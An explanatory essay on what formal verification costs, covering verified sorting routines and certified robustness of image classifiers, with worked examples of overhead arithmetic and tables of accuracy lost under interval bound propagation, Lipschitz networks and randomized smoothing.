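# What verification costs: measured losses in accuracy, speed and features

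## What verification is and how its cost is measured

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written statement of what it must do, with a machine checking every step of the proof. Testing checks a program's outputs on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the statement allows. Engineers have built verified compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and file systems. Machine-learning researchers also verify neural networks, but they usually prove something narrower, for instance that no small change to one particular image will alter the label a classifier gives it. A verified program may run slower than its unverified counterpart or lack some of its features, a certified classifier may mislabel more ordinary images, and producing the proofs takes work.

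The size of these losses matters to researchers who propose guaranteed-safe AI, meaning AI that developers would deploy only with a checked, quantitative argument that it meets a safety specification. If such systems turn out much slower, weaker or later than ordinary ones, competing developers will be tempted to skip the guarantee. This gap is usually called the safety tax, or alignment tax. It is what a safer system gives up in performance, money or time compared with the best unrestricted alternative. The Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the maximum tax, where the safe version has lost all its performance.

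### A sorting routine, specified and proved

Sorting is a good small example because everybody knows what a sorted list should look like. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations, contains a program of about ten lines. A helper function inserts a number into an already sorted list, just before the first element that is at least as large. To sort a list, the program sorts everything after the first element and then inserts the first element into the result.

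The specification states precisely what the program must do. For a sorting function, it requires that, for every list of numbers, the output is in order and is a permutation of the input (the same numbers, each as often as before). Both requirements are necessary, because a function that always returns the empty list satisfies the first, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second.

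The specification must also define "in order". The textbook counts a list as sorted if it is empty, if it has one element, or if its first element is no larger than its second and the list from the second element on is sorted. One could instead require that for any two positions, the earlier element is no larger than the later one. The definitions are equivalent, but correctness is relatively easy to prove with the first and much harder with the second, so the wording of a specification affects how much work the proof takes.

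A proof by induction covers infinitely many lists in a few lines. It uses the lemma that inserting a number into a sorted list gives a sorted list. The program returns the empty list unchanged, and the empty list is sorted. If the program sorts every list of length n correctly, then for a list of length n + 1 it sorts the last n elements correctly and inserts the remaining one, so by the lemma the result is sorted. A similar argument shows that the output is a permutation of the input.

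People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program with a formal language for definitions, theorems and arguments. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean are the best known. A proof assistant contains a proof checker, often called the kernel, which tests each step against the rules of the logic. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe the design goal as a small trusted checker combined with a proof search that may be untrusted, whether by a human, an automatic procedure or an AI system.

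This theorem does not cover speed. Insertion sort takes time proportional to the square of the list's length in the worst case, so the textbook program is provably correct but far too slow for a hundred million numbers. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter* (Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) verifies a Java version of one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms. The code is 900 lines long, and its top-level specification is eight. The proof required some 2,500 lines of annotations to guide the prover, a million proof steps (about 4,000 of them done by hand) and roughly four person-months of work. The proof attempt also exposed a bug that kept the original program from ever finishing on an array that held the same value many times.

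### The trusted computing base

The guarantee a proof gives still depends on things that nobody has proved correct, which together are called the trusted computing base. In *Efficient Verified Implementation of Introsort and Pdqsort*, Lammich (2020) verified two sorting routines modelled on those in widely used C++ libraries, and lists what must still be trusted: Isabelle's kernel, a formal description of the intermediate language LLVM, the code generator, and the LLVM compiler that produces the machine code. Lammich argues that this base is smaller than that of KeY, the Java prover used by Beckert and colleagues, which depends on a correct formal account of the whole Java language and on large automatic provers. Beckert and colleagues also assume that the machine never runs out of memory.

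The specification also belongs on the list. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

Checkers have bugs too. The *Lean 4.32.2* release notes (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) describe one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. An independently written checker did not share the flaw. Running a second checker is the obvious defence, but it adds checking time, and the one presented in *Lean4Lean* (2026) runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. This checking happens before the program is deployed, so users never notice the extra time.

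In a case from April 2026, ten AI agents had written a compression program in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file of under a gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had another AI agent attack the program with 105 million runs on malformed inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it did find a crash in the part that reads archive headers, for which nobody had written a theorem, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. Comparisons of verification costs therefore need to account for how much of each program the proof covers, since a low cost may mean that it covers very little.

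### Before, during, and input by input

In the Java sorter, the annotations are written in comments that an ordinary compiler ignores, so the proof adds no running time. When a verified program is slow, it is because its developers chose a simpler algorithm because it was easier to prove, left out an optimisation, or used a weaker compiler. Plain binary search would have been easier to verify for the step that assigns each number to a bucket, but Beckert and colleagues did the extra work to verify a faster method. That method avoids branches in the code, which slow modern processors when they are predicted wrongly.

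Checks during execution work differently. An optimisation to LLVM's C++ sorting routine removed some bounds checks, on the assumption that the caller's comparison function was consistent. Some callers passed inconsistent ones, and the routine could then read past the end of the array. *Add assertions for potential OOB reads in std::sort* (ldionne, 2023) added optional tests at the places that relied on the assumption. When switched on, such a test takes a little time on every run, and it catches the mistake when it happens but doesn't fix it.

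A certificate is a short piece of evidence that someone can check for one result. For example, a sorting routine could return, along with its output, a list of where each element came from. A small checker then passes over the data once, confirming that the numbers are in order, that each original position appears exactly once, and that each output number equals the input number at its listed position. Even if the sorter has bugs, the checker will reject a wrong answer. However, every input needs a new certificate and a new check, and sometimes the program can't produce a certificate. Certified image classifiers mostly work this way, giving a proof, or a statistical guarantee at a stated confidence, for one prediction on one image.

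### Kinds of cost

Lower accuracy is often the main drawback of verifying a classifier, since training that makes predictions easier to certify can also make more of them wrong. Sorting algorithms don't involve this tradeoff because their output is either right or wrong. Running time and memory matter for both. For example, a runtime checker may have to store records about the data it monitors. Missing features are easier to overlook. Lammich's version of pdqsort lacks a partitioning method that the original uses for certain kinds of data, and Beckert and colleagues verified only the single-threaded form of their algorithm.

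Verification also takes labour. Lammich spent about 100 hours on the first routine and about 30 on the second, which was more complicated, because most of the groundwork was already done. Both sorting projects predate AI agents that can write a verified program largely by themselves, so their hours are a poor guide to how long the same proofs would take now.

Delay is separate from labour, because a large team can still be late. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* splits the cost of aligning an AI model into performance lost, development effort, and time to deployment. Leike is writing about alignment training, which involves no proofs. The post suggests converting lost performance into money by measuring how much extra computing the safer model needs to get back to the old level. If it has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike puts the tax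 at 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but counting only the three extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

### Baselines and arithmetic

Overhead is the extra time, memory or computing that a verified system uses, divided by what the baseline uses. The baseline is the unverified system it is compared with. If the baseline takes 60 seconds and the verified system takes 80, the overhead is 80/60 − 1, or 33%. An overhead of 100% in time is a 2x slowdown.

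The operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser, in *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, collects ways of getting this wrong. One that Heiser sees all too often is to divide by the new figure, which turns the 33% into 25%. The error grows with the slowdown. In one published paper, a system call went from 0.39 to 2.28 microseconds and the authors reported a slowdown of 82.89%. Divided by the old time, the increase is 485%. (They later corrected it.)

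Even when a slowdown ratio is calculated correctly, it depends on which system is used as the baseline. AbsInt's *CompCert*, a vendor's leaflet for a verified C compiler, reports that the compiled code runs twice as fast as code from the ordinary compiler GCC with optimisation off, and 20% slower than GCC's code at optimisation level 3. A program that takes 100 seconds when compiled by GCC without optimisation would therefore take 50 with the verified compiler and a little over 40 with GCC at level 3. Only the comparison with level 3 should matter to someone who would never ship unoptimised code.

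The sorting comparisons have a subtler version of the same problem. On large arrays of random numbers, the verified routine of Beckert and colleagues was 1.33 to 1.83 times as fast as Java's built-in one. That is good evidence that verified code can be fast, but the two programs use different algorithms, so the factor does not isolate the effect of verification. Lammich compared verified and unverified versions of the same algorithms and found the verified routines within 20% of the originals, and sometimes faster, apart from one unexplained outlier. For integers, however, Lammich also disabled a faster partitioning method in the original that had not been verified. The result is a fair measure of the overhead of verification, but it leaves out the speed a user would lose by giving up that method. Repeated runs of the same program also varied by up to 17%, so a true overhead of 5% could easily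 go undetected.

Changes in percentages are easy to misread because they can be stated in percentage points or as relative changes. When the share of processor time that goes to overhead rises from 6% to 13%, it rises by seven percentage points and more than doubles. With classifiers, the choice of wording can make the same loss look smaller or larger. Suppose clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, falls from 90% to 80%. The classifier has then lost ten percentage points of accuracy, or 11% of its correct answers, and makes twice as many errors.

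Throughput is the work a system finishes per second, and latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. A small loss of throughput can come with a large increase in processor load per unit of data. Heiser gives the example of a network program that keeps the processor 60% busy. A modified version moves 10% less data and keeps the processor 100% busy. Reporting "10% overhead" would be wrong, because the modified version has also used up the idle time. Processor load per unit of data has risen from 0.6 to about 1.11 (1/0.9), an increase of 85%.

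The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. A microbenchmark times a single operation, while a macrobenchmark runs a realistic workload. If an operation accounts for 5% of a workload's time and verification makes it twice as slow, the microbenchmark shows a 100% increase in time, but the workload takes only 5% longer. Heiser accepts microbenchmarks alone only in rare cases where everyone agrees that one operation is critical, such as message passing between isolated programs in a microkernel. The choice of inputs can also make results misleading. Beckert and colleagues tested their sorter on ten kinds of array, and it lost its advantage on the four that were already in order or nearly so, because Java's routine detects such arrays and does almost no work.

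Finally, combining the results of many benchmarks into one figure is difficult. Lecture slides by Heiser (2010) give running times for several systems on two benchmarks, and two of those systems are enough to show why.

| | System X | System Y | Y divided by X | X divided by Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Benchmark 2 | 40 | 80 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | | | 1.25 | 1.25 |
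| Geometric mean of the ratios | | | 1 | 1 |

By the arithmetic mean, X and Y are each 25% slower than the other, depending on which is the baseline. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n ratios, avoids this contradiction because swapping the baseline gives the reciprocal. Fleming and Wallace recommended it for this reason in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986). But running both benchmarks once takes 60 units of time on X and 90 on Y, which can't be seen from a geometric mean of 1. The total is the better figure when total time matters to the user.

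## Accuracy lost by certifiably robust image classifiers

A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to a person. To make such a copy, an attacker calculates how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value and shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises the error. The altered copy is called an adversarial example, and the shift is called an adversarial perturbation. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation up to a stated size will change the classifier's label.

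Researchers write the size limit as ε, the perturbation radius, and usually measure it in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Digital images usually have 255 brightness steps per colour, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier provably labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried. True robust accuracy lies between the two, because a verifier can fail to prove that the classifier is robust on an image when it is, and an attack can miss a perturbation that would have caused a wrong label.

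The usual defence that comes without proofs is adversarial training, in which developers attack each training image and train the network on the altered version. It works fairly well against known attacks, but the resulting networks are very hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) allowed the verifier 1,000 seconds per image and could not certify any of the first ten images they tried on such networks.

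### Interval bound propagation

Certified training produces networks that a verifier can handle. Most of the leading methods rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper bound and carries the bounds forward layer by layer. Each interval has a centre μ and a radius r. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, the new centres and radii are

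μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every weight made positive. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. Most of these networks then apply a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, and for this step IBP simply applies the ReLU to both bounds.

A neuron with inputs 0.6 and 0.4, weights 2 and −1, and no bias term outputs 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If an attacker may move each input by 0.1, the output's radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If this output is the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", the label "cat" is certified because the lower bound is positive. If the attacker may move each input by 0.3, the radius is 0.9 and the lower bound is −0.1, so the label can no longer be certified. In this case an attack does exist, because inputs of 0.3 and 0.7 give −0.1.

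The bounds become loose with more layers. Suppose a second neuron has the same inputs and weights as the first, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always zero, but IBP bounds each neuron separately, so at a radius of 0.1 it puts the difference anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. A verifier using these bounds would flag possible misclassifications that cannot happen.

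During training, the IBP loss measures the error the network would make if all the worst values within the final bounds occurred at once. Reducing this loss pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow, but these weights also make it less able to tell similar images apart. Surprisingly, networks trained with tighter bounds consistently perform worse. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to the loss becoming discontinuous and harder to minimise.

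### Losses that mix attacks with bounds

An attack finds one bad perturbation, so the loss it produces can only underestimate the worst case. The IBP loss can only overestimate it. The best recent methods for ReLU networks train on a weighted mixture of the two. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, starts from a "teacher" network that has already had adversarial training, and trains a "student" of the same shape to minimise

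The student's training loss is (1 − α) times the distance between the teacher's prediction on the clean image and the student's prediction on the attacked image, plus α times the IBP loss.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight α controls how much influence the bounds have. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, lowering α raised clean accuracy and empirical robust accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed once α was too low.

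CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, is the standard test. At ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy. At 8/255 it reached 53.69% and 35.84%. Both certified figures were the best for ReLU networks. SortNet, which uses a special architecture in place of ReLU layers, did better than AD-CERT at 8/255, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, but much worse at 2/255, with 67.72% and 56.94%.

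Melis and colleagues also report how each student compares with its teacher. Mao and colleagues trained a network of the same seven-layer design without any defence, and adding it to the comparison shows where accuracy is lost.

| CIFAR-10 network | ε (ℓ∞) | Clean % | Under attack % | Certified % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 91.27 | | |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
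| AD-CERT student | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| AD-CERT student | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.60 percentage points, and making the network certifiable lowers it by another 9.46. At 8/255, these steps lower it by 17.72 points and a further 19.86. The certified network misclassifies 2.4 times as many unaltered images as the ordinary one at the smaller radius and 5.3 times as many at the larger.

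By comparison, the gap between the student's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy is small, at 3.31 points for 2/255 and 0.85 for 8/255. Even a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by no more than that, so most of the loss occurs before verification.

The split between the two steps depends on the teacher. Melis and colleagues also tried a teacher with 78.95% clean accuracy at 8/255, and its student reached 53.49%. With that pair, accuracy drops 12.32 points from adversarial training and another 25.46 from certifiability, though the total loss hardly changes. The 91.27% baseline is also modest, since much larger ordinary networks make very few mistakes on CIFAR-10. It is the right baseline for isolating the effect of training, but it understates how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a certified classifier over the best available one.

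### How much of the progress is tuning

A weak baseline can make a new training method look better than it is, as it can with a compiler. Mao and colleagues suspected this had happened in certified training, where papers often quoted an older method's published score instead of rerunning the method with the same verifier and the same care. They put six certified training methods into one code library, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers inside a network), and tuned every method.

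Nearly all the methods improved, and the older ones caught up. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the published certified accuracies at ε = 0.3 were 93.10% for plain IBP and 93.62% for the best newer methods. Mao and colleagues express this as an 8.15% reduction in certified error. After tuning, the scores were 93.80% and 93.95%, and the reduction shrank to 2.48%. (They divide by the newer method's error. Dividing by the baseline's gives 7.5% and 2.4%, and the conclusion is the same.)

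On CIFAR-10, the advantage over plain IBP depends on the radius. At 2/255, the lead of MTL-IBP, an earlier mixed-loss method, fell from 10.39 points to 8.42 after tuning, so most of it remained. At 8/255, the lead fell from 0.47 points to 0.13. AD-CERT's certified accuracy at this radius is 35.84%, only 0.56 points above tuned IBP, but its clean accuracy is about five points higher, at 53.69% against 48.51%.

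### 1-Lipschitz networks

A different approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. Suppose a classifier outputs one number, with positive meaning "cat" and negative meaning "dog". If the output for an image is 0.3 and K is 1, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can bring the output to zero, so the label cannot change within that radius. In general, the certified radius is the margin (here, the output's distance from zero) divided by K. With more than two classes, it is the smallest such radius over all the rival classes. Multiplying the network's output by ten does not increase the radius, because K also grows tenfold.

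Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on K for the whole network, but this bound may be far too high. For example, one layer might double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The certified radius would be four times too small. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input, avoid this problem because they preserve every distance. Networks that use them can have a constant of 1 and a bound that is close to exact.

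The constraint rules out much of what ordinary vision networks do. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a convolution applied to a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means it only shifts the image. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices for the rest of the mixing. They update these matrices in small steps that keep them orthogonal, which takes little enough computation to train networks of one to two billion parameters.

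With extra training images from a generative model, LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison had 87.2% clean accuracy and 78.3% certified accuracy at the same radius. LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls to 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained one network for each radius they wanted to certify. The network for radius 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, and the one for radius 1 has 41.0% and 22.4%. The ordinary pretrained classifier BEiT-large, which *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses as a component, labels 88.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. That is 31.6 and 47.6 points above the clean accuracy of the two certified networks.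 These gaps reflect differences in architecture and training as well as certification, so they are more useful for choosing between existing classifiers than for measuring the effect of the Lipschitz constraint alone.

Larger classifiers do better. The next table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, which is easier than using the full set.

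| What varies | Layers | Width | Clean % | Certified % | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 32 | 1024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 17.6 |
| Width | 32 | 1456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |
| Width | 32 | 2048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 19.6 |
| Width | 32 | 2896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Width | 32 | 4096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 21.7 |
| Depth | 8 | 2048 | 30.7 | 22.4 | 8.3 |
| Depth | 16 | 2048 | 43.5 | 24.7 | 18.8 |
| Depth | 64 | 2048 | 47.0 | 26.9 | 20.1 |
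| Depth | 128 | 2048 | 47.5 | 26.8 | 20.7 |
| Shape, at 1 billion parameters | 8 | 8192 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| Shape, at 1 billion parameters | 16 | 5792 | 50.4 | 29.2 | 21.2 |
| Shape, at 1 billion parameters | 64 | 2896 | 51.2 | 29.6 | 21.6 |
| Shape, at 1 billion parameters | 128 | 2048 | 50.1 | 28.9 | 21.2 |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters and adds three to four points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stops helping after about 64 layers. The network with 128 layers of width 2048 appears twice, with clean accuracies of 47.5% and 50.1%, so differences of a point or two between shapes may not mean much. If the trend in width continued, another 20 points of certified accuracy would require a network about 2,500 times as large. This extrapolates crudely from five data points, but it suggests that increasing size alone is an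 inefficient way to close the gap. Clean accuracy also rises faster than certified accuracy, so the difference between them grows.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins with probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the answer is safe within a Euclidean radius of

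(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The true probabilities are unknown, so the program estimates them from samples and the certificate holds only at a stated confidence.

Stronger noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the ImageNet accuracy of plain smoothing at radius zero from 67.1% to 57.3%. Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier recovers much of the loss. The best denoisers are diffusion models, image generators that have learned to remove noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing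 Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a denoiser estimates the noise incorrectly, it returns an image unlike those the classifier learned from. Training the classifier on the worst of these images raised certified accuracy.

In the ImageNet comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the highest figures are for DensePure, a diffusion-based smoothing method from 2022. Its certified accuracy is 67.0% at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2. LipNeXt reaches only 22.4% at radius 1 in the same norm, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, LipNeXt's certific
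ates have no statistical error and don't need thousands of runs per image. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates under smoothing below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. For many other uses, a gain of about 45 points in certified accuracy would justify a 0.1% risk.

Some reported certificates are weaker because they rest on an estimate instead of a proved upper bound. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 90.14% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.25. These results would be remarkable if proved, but the method estimates the Lipschitz constant of its image encoder with a technique called CLEVER. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large, so these figures aren't comparable with proved ones.

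### Comparing norms and radii

LipNeXt's 81.7% at 36/255 and AD-CERT's 35.84% at 8/255 are not directly comparable, because LipNeXt's radius limits the Euclidean size of the change to the whole image, while AD-CERT's limits the change to each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 makes a Euclidean change of 8/255 × √3072, or about 443/255, more than twelve times LipNeXt's radius.

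*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for converting certificates. A Euclidean certificate of radius r on an image with d values guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65/255, less than one brightness step. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, because an attacker might put the whole change into a single value. Neither certificate implies the other, and classifiers can be meaningfully ranked only on the same dataset, with the same norm and radius.

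### Explanations for the gap

Part of the loss may be unavoidable. If two images from different classes are less than twice the radius apart, no classifier can classify both correctly and robustly. According to theoretical results that Emmanouilidis and colleagues build on, when classes are equally common, a robust classifier can exist only if each class is concentrated in a small region of the space of possible images. One is certain to exist if those regions also stay apart when expanded by twice the radius. Nobody knows how to find these regions for real photographs, so the theory can't be used to calculate the limit for CIFAR-10.

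The measurements suggest that current robust classifiers are well short of the best achievable clean and certified accuracy. People barely notice a change of 8/255, so the correct label almost always stays the same, and a classifier could in principle recover it. The trade-off nearly vanishes on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where the digits are easy to tell apart. AD-CERT has 99.25% clean and 98.53% certified accuracy there, against 99.50% clean for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, more data and parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 85.0% to 92.7% and its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 81.7%, which could not have happened if the network had already been at the limit.

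Some images seem hard for every method. Mao and colleagues took six certified MNIST networks and counted the test images that none of them could certify. At ε = 0.3 there were 452 out of 10,000, and there would have been almost none if the networks' failures were independent. They found the same pattern with other architectures and datasets, and suggest that the difficulty comes from the images themselves. However, all six training methods rely on IBP, so some of the shared failures may come from IBP instead.

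Loose bounds better explain the ℓ∞ results, though they lower accuracy through training and not in the final check. The verifier loses at most 3.31 points on the AD-CERT students. But the training loss contains the IBP bounds, and a network can reduce it by becoming less sensitive than the task requires. Mao and colleagues measured how close each network's IBP bounds were to the best possible ones under a local approximation. Close agreement is a sign that training has constrained the weights heavily. At small radii, the networks with the least agreement had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii, all the networks had much closer agreement, and reducing it no longer reliably improved certified accuracy. AD-CERT's settings are consistent with these results, with α at 0.01 for radius 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255.

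It is harder to judge whether too little network capacity lowers accuracy. IBP training switches off many neurons, and researchers had assumed that this wasted part of the network. But on MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that two newer methods switched off more neurons than plain IBP and were still more accurate. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, adversarial training kept more neurons active but none of the certified methods did, so capacity may matter more there. Capacity almost certainly matters for Lipschitz networks, given the results in the scaling table.

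Certified accuracy also depends on the amount of training data, which changes the effect of model size. Without extra images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images eliminated it.

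In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) trained four Lipschitz architectures with up to ten million generated images. SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 rose to 41.78%, above the 40.39% reported earlier, while its clean accuracy stayed almost the same at 54.75%. Gains were mostly negligible beyond one million images, unlike in adversarial training, where earlier studies had found that larger models could use more data. A method based on bound propagation got much worse with the extra images. A shortage of data therefore explains some of the accuracy gap for Lipschitz networks, but there is little sign that it explains the gap for networks trained with interval bound propagation.

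### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that the label will not change near a given image, but the label may still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, so all of its answers are certifiable but most are wrong. Benchmarks avoid this problem by counting a certified image only if the classifier also labels it correctly, but the operator of a deployed system does not know the correct labels.

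For the same reason, a certificate cannot show that an image is free of tampering. If an attacker has already pushed an image well into the wrong class, the classifier may certify the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search, which makes their attacks more efficient. The usual certificates also don't cover attacks that rotate or move an image instead of making small changes to its pixel values. They conclude that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and may harm it if operators believe the word "guaranteed" and drop their other defences.

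Cullen and colleagues accept, up to a point, that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they expect false confidence to outweigh the benefit. They could be wrong about how operators will behave. The limits on what a certificate proves don't depend on that prediction, and they apply as much to the 65% of CIFAR-10 images that AD-CERT certifies at 2/255 as to a classifier with a perfect score.

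## Compute needed to certify a neural network

Each image needs its own robustness certificate, whereas a sorting routine can be proved correct once for all inputs. Lipschitz networks make certifying an image take almost no computation, but they require more work in training and lose some accuracy. Randomized smoothing takes thousands of runs of the network per image. For an ordinary ReLU network, a verifier may search for 15 minutes without reaching an answer.

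### Sampling

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the standard smoothing procedure before proposing a faster one. The program classifies a small batch of noisy copies of the image to pick a candidate class. It then classifies n more copies and counts how many of them get that class. From this count it calculates a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the class. The bound may be wrong with a small probability δ, usually 0.001. If p is 0.5 or less, the program abstains. Otherwise the certified Euclidean radius is

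R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise, as before. This is the earlier two-class formula with the runner-up's probability set to the highest value it could have, 1 − p.

If all n copies are assigned the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is the nth root of δ, because a class with exactly that probability would be chosen n times in a row with probability δ. With δ = 0.001, the number of copies limits the radius as follows.

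| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

A thousand times as much computing therefore makes the largest possible radius about two and a half times as large. The gain is smaller when the copies disagree. If the network assigns 90% of them to the winning class, the radius is about 0.76σ with 100 copies and 1.26σ with 100,000, and it can't exceed 1.28σ with any number of copies.

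Hu and colleagues object that lowering the rate of false certificates takes significantly more noisy copies, but the formula suggests that certifying large radii adds more to the compute smoothing needs. When all copies agree, the number needed for a given radius grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so going from one false certificate in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies.

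Using 100,000 copies of each image, Lin and colleagues took 9.8 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 71 days. This helps explain why, according to Hu and colleagues, most studies of smoothing test at most 1,000 images. Small devices are far slower, since they can't process many copies at once. A Raspberry Pi 4 took 11.5 minutes to certify one CIFAR-10 image with SqueezeNet, a compact network.

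### Searching

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label or finds one that does. It can do this for ReLU networks because each ReLU has only two modes, passing its input through unchanged or outputting zero. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, whose minimum is easy to find.

Suppose the margin between "cat" and "dog" is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Interval bounds treat the two ReLUs separately and allow both to equal 1 at once, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5 and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the range of x at 0. In each half, one ReLU is zero and the other is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the label is certified.

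In branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds, splits the problem on a ReLU that could be either active or inactive, and repeats until it has proved every branch or found a counterexample. With k such ReLUs there may be 2^k branches, although good bounds eliminate most of them early. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. One competition benchmark illustrates why by encoding logic puzzles as networks with a single hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on every such network would also solve the puzzles quickly.

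The time needed to certify a network depends heavily on how developers trained it. The ten failures in a row on adversarially trained networks, mentioned earlier, are a small sample, and they would happen about a third of the time even if a tenth of all images were verifiable. But Melis and colleagues got the same result for all five of their teachers.

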